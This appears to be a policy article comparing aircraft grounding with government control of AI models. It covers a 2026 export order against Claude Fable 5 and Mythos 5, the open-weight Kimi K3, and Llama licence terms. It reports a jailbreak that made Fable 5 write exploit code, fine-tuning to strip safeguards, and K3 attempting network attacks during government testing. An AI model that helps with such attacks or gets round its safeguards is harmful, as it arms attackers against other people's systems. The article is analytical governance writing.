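# Open-Weight AI Models and the Missing Operator in Aviation-Style Licensing

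## How aviation ties every aircraft to someone who can be grounded

Aviation-style licensing of artificial intelligence (AI) is the idea that governments should control powerful AI models much as they control airliners. An agency would examine a model before release, license whoever runs it, and order the model out of service if it proved dangerous. Various authors have proposed such schemes since 2023. They are hardest to apply to open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run.

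An aviation regulator can keep an aircraft on the ground because it knows who owns and flies the aircraft, and because the law requires those people to obey. Someone who has downloaded an AI model may be unknown to every regulator and may hold no permission that a regulator could take away. The seriousness of that gap depends on what makes grounding work for aircraft. The United States is a convenient example because it has a written chain of certificates and one well-documented grounding.

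### Models, copies and two kinds of licence

An AI model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a short program that does arithmetic with them. The developer, the organisation that trains the model, starts with more or less random numbers and adjusts them in many small steps until the model gives useful answers. Training a leading model takes a great deal of hardware and money. Running the finished model takes far less, and copying it is like copying any other large file. Anyone who has the weights, the program and adequate hardware needs nothing more from the developer to run the model.

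With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers run by the developer or its partners. Users' questions and the model's answers pass through those servers, so the developer can monitor them, refuse a customer, add a filter, replace the model with a corrected version overnight, or shut it down. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. The downloaded copy runs on the user's own machine or on one rented from a host, a company that stores weights for download or runs models for customers. Many developers offer the same model both ways, and shutting down the hosted service does not affect the downloaded copies.

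Anyone who has the weights can also change them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of data, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write better clinical notes, while someone else might fine-tune the same model to remove the safeguards its developer built in to stop harmful use. Either result is a derivative model, which its maker can publish under a new name. One release can therefore lead to many models, most of which the original developer has never seen.

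A model's developer designs it and its operator runs it, as Boeing designs an aircraft and an airline runs it. The operator of a hosted model is the developer or a business partner under contract, while the operator of a downloaded copy is the person who downloaded it.

The word "licence" causes confusion here because lawyers and programmers use it for different things. A regulatory licence is a government permission without which an activity is illegal, and the government can withdraw it. The U.S. Code section *Prohibitions and exemption* bars anyone from operating a civil aircraft in air commerce without an airworthiness certificate, working as a pilot without a pilot's certificate, or running an airline without an operating certificate. Model licence terms are the private conditions, in contract or copyright, under which a developer publishes its weights. If a user breaks them, the developer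 has a legal claim if it can find the user and chooses to sue. No official takes part, and the copy keeps working in the meantime. Releasing a model "under a licence" therefore does not submit it to licensing in the aviation sense.

### The chain of certificates

An ordinary airline flight needs all of the following documents from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Some drones and home-built aircraft lack one or more of them.

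| Link | Who holds it | What it permits | What the holder loses if the FAA suspends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The company responsible for the design | The design, once for the whole model | The approval behind every aircraft of that type |
| Production certificate | The manufacturer | Building copies of the approved design | Permission to build under that certificate |
| Registration | The owner | Entry of one aircraft in the national register | The aircraft's legal identity |
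| Airworthiness certificate | The owner, and it stays with the aircraft | Flight by that one machine | That machine's permission to fly |
| Air carrier operating certificate | The airline | Commercial carriage of passengers or cargo | The right to do business as an airline |
| Airman certificate | An individual, such as a pilot | Work in a stated capacity | The right to do that work |

The first step is approval of the design. Under the U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates*, the FAA issues a type certificate when it finds that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the minimum standards. The proposals to license AI models before release borrow mostly from this step. But a type certificate alone does not allow any particular aircraft to fly. Each aircraft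 also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which requires it to conform to the approved design and be in a condition to fly safely.

Registration attaches a name to an aircraft, and the FAA does not use it mainly to enforce safety. Under the FAA rule reproduced by the legal database Casemine (2016), the agency may suspend or revoke a registration for any cause that makes the aircraft ineligible for one. But under a criminal provision in the U.S. Code (2011), it is a crime to knowingly and willfully fly an aircraft that is eligible for registration while knowing that it is unregistered, or that the FAA has suspended or revoked its registration.

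Pilots are just as easy to find, because the FAA numbers and records each pilot's certificate under the *Airman certificates* section of the U.S. Code, and the certificate carries the holder's name, address and description. An airline also breaks the law if it employs a pilot who has no certificate for the job.

Section 44709 of the U.S. Code gives the FAA its general power to take certificates away. The FAA may reinspect an aircraft or re-examine a pilot at any time, and if it decides that safety and the public interest require it, it may amend, suspend or revoke any certificate issued under the same chapter. That covers every row of the table except registration. Normally the FAA must hear the holder's answer before it acts, and an appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency, puts the order on hold. In an emergency, the FAA can skip the hearing and make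 the order effective at once. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the Board to review whether there is an emergency. The Board must rule on that within five days and decide the appeal within 60.

These deadlines matter for the comparison with AI. Aviation law can let an official act first and argue afterwards because the person subject to the order has something to lose and an address where the FAA can send it.

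### Why the duty outlives the manufacturer

Manufacturers go bankrupt, merge, or lose interest in old designs, but their aircraft keep flying for decades. If manufacturers alone had to deal with newly discovered defects, a large part of the fleet would eventually have nobody responsible for it. US rules avoid this by placing the duty on whoever operates the aircraft.

An airworthiness directive is an FAA order that makes a correction a condition of further operation. Under *Airworthiness Directives* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and thinks the condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. "Anyone who operates a product" that does not meet the directive is in violation of section 39.7, whether or not the manufacturer still exists. Each flight is a separate violation,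 and the FAA has explained, in a discussion of the rule's wording, that this includes flights by an aircraft that once complied but for whatever reason no longer does.

A companion rule, the eCFR's *§ 91.403 General*, makes the owner or operator primarily responsible for keeping the aircraft airworthy, which expressly includes complying with airworthiness directives. Commuter and charter companies have the same responsibility for their fleets under the eCFR's *Responsibility for airworthiness*. Under the eCFR's *Civil aircraft airworthiness*, nobody may operate an aircraft that is not airworthy, and the pilot in command must determine its condition. An aircraft that has changed owners several times therefore still has someone who must fix it or keep it on the ground.

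A directive applies to each product it identifies "even if an individual product has been changed" in the area that the directive addresses, so an owner cannot avoid it by modifying the aircraft. An owner whose alterations make the prescribed repair impossible must ask the FAA to approve another method, and must either show that the alteration removed the unsafe condition or propose specific steps to deal with it. A modified aircraft is the aviation counterpart of a derivative model, but an aircraft with a rebuilt wing is still on the register and still has an owner, so the FAA knows where to send the directive. No comparable register tracks a set of weights through successive rounds of fine-tuning.

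Operators are still legally required to correct a defect without the manufacturer's help, but they may be unable to make the repair. Directives often incorporate a service document that the manufacturer wrote, and for a fault deep in the flight software, nobody else may be able to write one. (If the document conflicts with the directive, the operator must follow the directive.) Anyone may propose an alternative to the FAA, but if nobody does the engineering, operators cannot comply and the aircraft stay on the ground. This is expensive but safe, and it happens because the default is that nobody may fly an aircraft with an uncorrected defect.

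### The 737 MAX order of 13 March 2019

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737-8 of the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737-8 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 on board. Three days after the second crash, the FAA issued an emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), that grounded both models, which together made up the 737 MAX series.

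The FAA addressed the order to operators, as its title shows. It covered everyone operating the aircraft in US territory and operators with US certificates anywhere in the world, so a Mexican airline could not fly a MAX into Texas and a US airline could not fly one between two foreign cities. An aircraft already in the air could continue to its next planned landing but could not take off again. The FAA could still issue special permits, for instance to fly an empty aircraft to storage or for repairs, and experimental certificates for Boeing to test a new design.

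The FAA did this without suspending any certificates. It used a separate statutory power to issue emergency orders that take effect immediately, and kept the loss of certificates as a threat against anyone who disobeyed. An individual or small business faced a civil penalty of up to $13,333 per flight. A pilot faced up to $1,466 per flight, or loss of the pilot's certificate. An airline could lose its operating certificate, and the government could ask a federal court to enforce the order. For a company whose whole business is flying, losing the certificate is the most serious of these penalties, because the fines are small compared with the price of an airliner.

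A week later the agency notified its foreign counterparts. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) counted 387 airplanes in the worldwide fleet as of 11 March, 74 of them on the US register, and listed all 59 operators by name. They included American, Southwest and United, dozens of foreign airlines, and Fertitta Enterprises, which is not an airline.

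The US order did not bind all of these aircraft. About 313 were on other countries' registers, and the FAA could keep them out of American airspace but could not stop them flying elsewhere. Other regulators did that, and most of those that mattered acted before the FAA. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) described the order as a retreat from the FAA's earlier reassurances, after airlines and regulators from dozens of countries, including Canada and the European Union, had grounded their fleets. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had issued two documents on the evening of 12 March. *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019) covered every 737-8 and 737-9 by serial number, and *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019) covered non-European airlines that held EASA's authorisation to fly the type into, within or out of the Union. The worldwide grounding therefore consisted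 of separate national and regional orders, each based on an authority's power over particular operators or over its own airspace.

The FAA's order set out no method of checking whether operators obeyed. Penalties per flight only make sense if someone can count flights, but this is not difficult for airliners. A 737 takes off from an airport, under air traffic control, with its registration painted on the fuselage and often more than a hundred people inside. The FAA's reasons for the order also give some indication of how traceable flights are. They included newly refined satellite tracking of the Ethiopian aircraft's path, which the agency had within three days of a crash in another country. The permit system helped too, since any MAX flight in US territory after the aircraft's first landing under the order was a violation unless it had an official exception.

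### What ended the grounding

The FAA had already tried to correct the problem after the Lion Air crash, when it issued a directive requiring new flight manual procedures for crews to follow if the aircraft's tail surfaces began to push the nose down. The directive appeared in the Federal Register in December 2018, about three months before the Ethiopian crash.

The eventual repair changed the aircraft itself. The FAA traced the unsafe condition to a single sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, flight-control software called MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required new software that needs readings from both sensors, shuts MCAS off for the rest of the flight if the two differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time, and lets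 it act only once for each high reading. Operators also had to revise the flight manual, install new display software, reroute some wiring, test the sensors and make a check flight. The FAA required the software, manual, wiring and sensor work to be done "before further flight".

The FAA estimated that installing the flight-control software would take an hour of labour, at $85, and that the wiring would cost up to $10,505 for each aircraft. The priced items together came to at most $11,610 per aircraft, or about $836,000 for the 72 airplanes then on the US register, excluding the check flight, pilot training and everything Boeing spent. The work on each aircraft took days, but the grounding lasted more than twenty months. Most of that time went into deciding what the correction should be. The FAA published a proposal in August 2020, received about 230 submissions on it, and tested the new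 procedures in September with the Brazilian, Canadian and European regulators and airline pilots of varied experience. Some commenters wanted the type permanently banned. The FAA replied that the required changes dealt with the unsafe condition and that it had no factual basis for a permanent grounding.

This stage depended on Boeing, which wrote the instructions for modifying the aircraft. The FAA approved them on 17 November 2020, a day before it issued the directive, according to its *737 MAX Timeline* (2020).

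The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) lifted the order in stages. From 18 November, the order no longer covered new aircraft, because they would get their first certificates under the amended design. It also stopped covering foreign-registered aircraft in US airspace that day, but the FAA kept the right under the Chicago Convention, the main aviation treaty, to restrict access where the home authority did not require the new design or something equally safe. For the existing US fleet, the order ended on 20 November, when the directive took effect and replaced the ban with a conditional one. An airline could fly each aircraft again once it had done the required work on that aircraft and met the other requirements, including new pilot training.

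The FAA had to rely on other governments to apply the directive to aircraft abroad. Annex 8 of the treaty required the FAA, as the authority of the country where the design originated, to send the directive to its counterparts, and required them to take appropriate action. The FAA wrote that it "expects" them to adopt similar requirements. This wording is weaker than "before further flight", but it worked because the foreign operators also had regulators who could ground them.

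### Four conditions for grounding

Grounding in this sense needs four things, and the MAX case shows that a regulator can have one without the others.

1. An identifiable operator. The FAA could name all 59. For AI this means knowing who is running a given model, which is a harder thing to know than who trained it.

2. A legal duty on that operator. The FAA knew perfectly well that Ethiopian Airlines flew the MAX, but outside US territory it could not order that airline to stop. The duty has to come from a government with a hold on the operator, through a certificate, a court or control of the place where the operation happens. Model licence terms create a duty to the developer, which is a different thing.

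3. Visible operation. A penalty for each flight is worth little if flights leave no trace. A model running on a private machine has no runway and no air traffic controller, and may send nothing over a network at all.

4. A correction that the regulator can impose. Without one, the regulator must choose between banning the product for good and letting a known hazard back into use. The correction has to reach the individual machine, and it has to be good enough, which the flight-manual change of 2018 was not. With a hosted model, the developer can replace the weights on its own servers. With an open-weight model it can publish a better version, but the old copies go on running until the people who hold them choose to replace them.

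## Claude Fable 5 ordered offline, Kimi K3 beyond recall

In June 2026 the US government ordered an American developer to cut off foreign users of two AI models, and by the end of the evening the developer had switched both off for everyone. Five weeks later a Chinese developer released a rival model and then published its weights, after which no government could withdraw it completely. All four conditions for grounding held for the American models, though the legal duty was open to doubt. For the Chinese model, they held at best for copies run by companies that a regulator could find.

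### An order that took effect the same evening

Anthropic, a US developer, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Both were hosted models, which customers reached through Anthropic's service or cloud companies.

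At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend access to its Fable and Mythos models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The letter cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), released that night. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, which Fortune published at 12:25 am, reported that the Commerce Department had sent the letter and had used its export control powers. Anthropic had already disabled the models by then.

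An order about foreigners became a shutdown for everyone because Anthropic could not tell who was foreign. It had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and because the order took effect immediately it had no time to build one. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. (US export law can treat giving such a person access to controlled technology as a "deemed export".)

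The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) pointed out that individual logins were only part of the difficulty. Many companies build a model into their own software, which sends it requests automatically. An American firm's sales platform might forward a question from an employee in Mumbai, and Anthropic would see only the American firm's account. Anthropic could be sure of obeying the order that evening only by cutting off every customer. Its older and less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

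### How the models came back

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, or a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained an additional classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the older Opus 4.8 handles the request instead. But it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

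On 26 June the government approved returning Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

The settlement included several security promises as well as the new classifier. Officials withdrew what was formally a licence requirement after Anthropic made those promises, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's list includes early government access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The company also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon,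 Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easy it is to find. Governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies action, whereas the FAA has a legal test, the "unsafe condition", for issuing an airworthiness directive.

The order was withdrawn after 18 days, while the 737 MAX grounding lasted more than twenty months. The cases differ enormously in seriousness, and Anthropic's correction addressed only one jailbreak technique in a model that the company says nobody can make fully resistant to jailbreaks. But the correction was far easier to deliver, because Anthropic could put the new classifier between the model and all its users at once, while mechanics had to work on each 737 separately.

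### A legal basis that nobody outside can check

The government did not publish the letter, its reasons or the law it relied on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) judged the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis. That act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs an export licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent such "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to American suppliers of computer chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China.

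If the June order was a letter of this kind, it applied to every foreign national in the world. Just Security called that breadth unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, one of the most capable models of its day.

A method of finding software flaws also does not seem to fit a power concerned with weapons of mass destruction, at least on the facts Anthropic has given. The department may have had other evidence or used another part of the act, but outsiders cannot tell without the text.

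Aviation law is much clearer about emergency orders. An airline that loses its certificate in an emergency knows which statute the FAA used and can get a ruling within days. Anthropic's account of how it got its models back online describes negotiations with officials and mentions no hearing or appeal.

### Kimi K3, from hosted model to download

Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July. For the first eleven days it was a hosted model, so Moonshot could have changed or withdrawn it as easily as Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, carried a countdown to 27 July, when the company would publish the weights.

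K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that Moonshot called it the first open-source model in its size class, and confirmed that the weights were released on 27 July as promised. The programmer Simon Willison gave the size of the download that day as 1.56 terabytes (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). An ordinary external hard drive can hold that much, but running the model takes much more equipment than storing it.

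The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can build a working attack from a known vulnerability in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. Models earn credit for intermediate stages. K3 scored 32% over 41 vulnerabilities, while GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks a month earlier, scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

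The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best US models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

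K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. (The testers switched off the US models' surrounding safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on.) So before the weights were public, a US government body had reported that K3 would attempt offensive work when asked. In June, the US government had shut down a heavily protected model over one jailbreak. K3's lower ability gave officials some reason to be calmer about it, but even if they had wanted to stop the release, they could not have given a Beijing company the kind of order they had given Anthropic.

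### Copies, hosts and licence terms

Nobody knows how many copies of K3 exist. Moonshot's Hugging Face page showed 230 people waiting for it shortly before the release, but that number is a poor guide to how many people copied it afterward. A download count from the site would also be unreliable, because one person may download the same files several times, and it would miss copies shared elsewhere. Even an exact count of copies would not show how many people use K3, since one copy at a commercial host can serve many thousands of users.

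Hosting is easier to document. On 27 July OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to various hosts, already offered K3 through seven of them. Willison found that most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $15 per million output tokens. Nvidia, the American chipmaker, also lists K3 in its model catalogue.

Moonshot attached conditions to the download. Lv described them as a modified version of the MIT licence, a short, very permissive licence common in open-source software. Willison quoted the new text and noted that it no longer uses that name. A company that runs models for customers must now make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million over any twelve consecutive months. This gives Moonshot contractual leverage over the larger hosts, but that leverage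 is private and serves Moonshot's business interests. A regulator could use it only if Moonshot agreed to help.

### The American response

US officials began by accusing Moonshot of cheating. On 23 July, Stan (2026) reported in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* that a White House official said the company had used banned Nvidia chips and "distilled" American models to build K3. Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the official. According to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, the White House named Fable 5 as the source model, alleged "industrial-scale" theft and threatened sanctions.

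Moonshot denied the accusations, according to a CNN report that the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 carried in translation. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected them too, in a statement published in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET noted that the ministry also called distillation widespread in both countries.

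Even if the charge about Fable 5 is true, the dates limit how much that model could have contributed to K3. The public could use Fable 5 from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, and K3 came out on 16 July, which leaves about 18 days for gathering outputs and training on them. That is enough time for a last round of fine-tuning but not for building a model of K3's size from scratch, so any contribution from Fable 5 probably came late.

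Officials and industry figures discussed several responses, including putting Moonshot on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist. Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the department was formally investigating Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips, and that an administration official called the discussions about listing Moonshot preliminary. Another possible response was to restrict the use of Chinese open-weight models in the United States. Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that the idea of such restrictions had become a public argument in Silicon Valley by 28 July.

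On 23 November, four months after the threat of sanctions, the department added seven firms to the Entity List on suspicion of diverting AI chips to China. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) names all seven, and Moonshot is not among them. The government may have taken other steps against Moonshot in the meantime.

### Which powers reach the company and which reach the copies

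The table compares the two models on the four conditions for grounding.

| Condition | Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 | Kimi K3 after 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable operator | Anthropic and its cloud partners | Moonshot and commercial hosts, but not people with private copies |
| Legal duty | An export-control order, on an unpublished legal basis | Chinese law for Moonshot and local law for hosts; for most private users, nothing specific to the model except Moonshot's terms |
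| Visible operation | All requests pass through company servers, and Anthropic keeps customer data for 30 days | Hosts can monitor their own customers; private use may leave no trace |
| A correction the regulator can impose | A new classifier that covers every user at once | A safer version from Moonshot, which anyone with the old weights can ignore |

Washington does have ways to hurt Moonshot. A company on the Entity List needs US approval to obtain American exports. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* expected the Commerce Department to refuse such approval to Megaspeed, the cloud company at the centre of the November listings. How much a listing hurts depends on its terms. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* quoted a former US official, Chris McGuire, who thought Megaspeed's listing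 would have almost no effect. The department had left out a provision extending the restrictions to goods made abroad with American technology, and a factory in Taiwan makes most of Nvidia's AI processors. Tom's Hardware answered that a separate worldwide rule already covers the most advanced chips.

A listing would make it harder for Moonshot to train its next model and run its own hosted service, but it would not affect K3's weights. The accusation about banned chips also gives some reason to doubt export controls, because either the controls already in force failed to keep the chips from Moonshot, or Moonshot built K3 without breaking them.

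The Chinese government could give Moonshot a direct order. Its role is roughly that of the FAA in the MAX case, as the authority of the country where the design originated. But AI has no equivalent of the Chicago Convention, which obliged the FAA to share its correction with other authorities. The one Chinese ministry to comment also defended the company.

If Moonshot wanted to cooperate fully, it could shut down its own service, take the weights off Hugging Face and publish a version with better safeguards. These steps would slow the spread of new copies but not affect existing ones. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that once a developer has published weights, its options for monitoring and withdrawal "are lost permanently".

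To control the existing copies, a government has to go to whoever is running them. American authorities can find American hosts, and banks, hospitals and other organisations with legal departments would take a ban on use seriously. It would matter much less to a criminal with a private copy. Semafor's technology editor argued that you "can't stop software at the border", and the power behind the June order would not help, because that order controlled what foreigners could obtain from an American company, whereas K3 came into the country from abroad.

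### How far behind open-weight models are

The gap would matter less if open-weight models were always far weaker than hosted ones. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured the lag using the research organisation Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average delay was four months.

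That figure depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index on many random samples of the test scores, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When they required its main score to be higher, the delay grew to six months. They also think they have probably understated the gap, because leading developers do not always release their best models. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so on this index open-weight models have not been closing the gap.

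In July 2026 UK AISI estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on cyber tasks alone. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from February on 70 short tasks and a closed model from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. The institute put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. By October the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber ability at 6 to 7 months. The two organisations use different tests, so it is unclear from their figures whether the gap widened again.

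An average delay is a poor guide when progress comes in jumps. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. The institute warned that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match them. K3 had not matched them on ExploitBench in July, when it failed to run its own code on any of the 41 targets.

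A regulator who controls only hosted models can keep a new ability scarce for roughly as long as the delay. An 18-day order is well short of that. An order as long as the MAX grounding would last about three to five times the estimated delay, and well before it ended, people could download a model about as capable as the one the regulator was keeping offline.

The regulator can still use those months to prepare. UK AISI calls them a "preparation time" in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar models without the safeguards. The June order looks odd because it also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that had it for this work. The US organisations that the government approved got it back after two weeks. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over access for the other domestic and foreign partners.

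Software developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and anyone who studies the fix can work out the flaw. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each, that required only one click from the victim. No regulator can add a classifier to every copy of GLM-5.3, but browser developers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

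### When the regulator may be wrong

Hosting looks safer in this comparison because the government can switch a hosted model off. That power is an advantage only if the government has good reasons to use it, and in June the evidence was disputed.

Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report. It said that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. It also said that every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If so, the order deprived attackers of very little, because they could have used models it did not cover.

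Anthropic had a great deal at stake when it made these claims. It had confidentially filed for a stock market listing that month, and a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, but this is weaker evidence without confirmation from CAISI. The government has not published its case, so outsiders cannot compare the two sides.

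In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which the company challenged in court. Kahn reported that some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and called it "cartoonish" either way. The security researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic, arguing that it had advertised Mythos as too dangerous for general release and had little reason to complain when a government believed it. Both explanations may be partly true, and a published order with reasons would have helped to tell them apart.

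The four conditions determine whether an order will work, not whether it is justified. In aviation, other rules cover justification. The FAA published its reasons for grounding the MAX and took public comments on the correction. Anthropic asked for something similar on the night of the shutdown. It said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts, and that this order did not meet that description.

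Abrupt shutdown orders may also weaken a government's power to take models offline. UK AISI lists as a benefit of open weights that a provider cannot change or withdraw a model once people are using it. A foreign company that lost Fable 5 on a Friday evening, without notice or explanation, has a practical reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve. If many customers do the same, fewer will depend on models that a government can switch off.

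## Limits on use after release in Llama and gpt-oss

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer switch the model off, but it can still try to limit how people use the copies. It can attach conditions to the download and sue anyone who breaks them. It can also build safeguards into the weights, so that every copy includes them. Meta attaches conditions to its Llama models, and a reported breach in 2024 shows how little it can do when someone ignores them. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it studied how well built-in safeguards would hold.

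### What the terms forbid

An acceptable-use policy lists the uses of a model that its developer forbids. Meta includes one in the Llama licence, and it rules out military use. Responsible-AI licences, or RAILs, similarly let people run, copy and modify a model but prohibit a set of harmful applications. BigScience, the research project behind the language model BLOOM, published early RAILs in 2022.

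Most open-weight models have no acceptable-use policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. It found a stated licence for 425 of them but an acceptable-use policy for only 106, or 21.2%. About 61% used permissive open-source licences such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which do not restrict what a model is used for. The omission is deliberate, since the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, rejects any that discriminate against a field of activity, for example by banning weapons work.

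Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, have permissive licences. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for them, but neither the licences nor the model cards (the description pages on Hugging Face) mention it.

Some developers have changed their minds about such terms. According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025), the image generator Stable Diffusion started under a licence with use restrictions, moved to an open-source licence, and then went back to a RAIL. The Chinese developer DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. One reason for the hesitation is that these clauses have not been standardised or tested in court.

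### What a breach costs

In practice only the developer can sue over a breach of the licence, because it is the other party to the contract and owns any copyright in the weights. A victim of misuse or a government would need some other legal ground. According to *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), breaking a software licence may be both a breach of contract and, "to the extent copyright applies", copyright infringement. The publisher may then end the agreement and claim compensation for financial harm. For wilful copyright infringement, US courts can award up to $150,000 per work.

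That ceiling is low by aviation standards because it applies per work, not per use. A person who runs a model a million times has infringed one work at most. Under the 737 MAX order, an individual or small business faced a penalty of up to $13,333 per flight, so the penalties for twelve illegal flights could exceed that ceiling. Compensation for financial harm is also a weak deterrent, since a developer that gives its model away loses no sale when someone misuses it.

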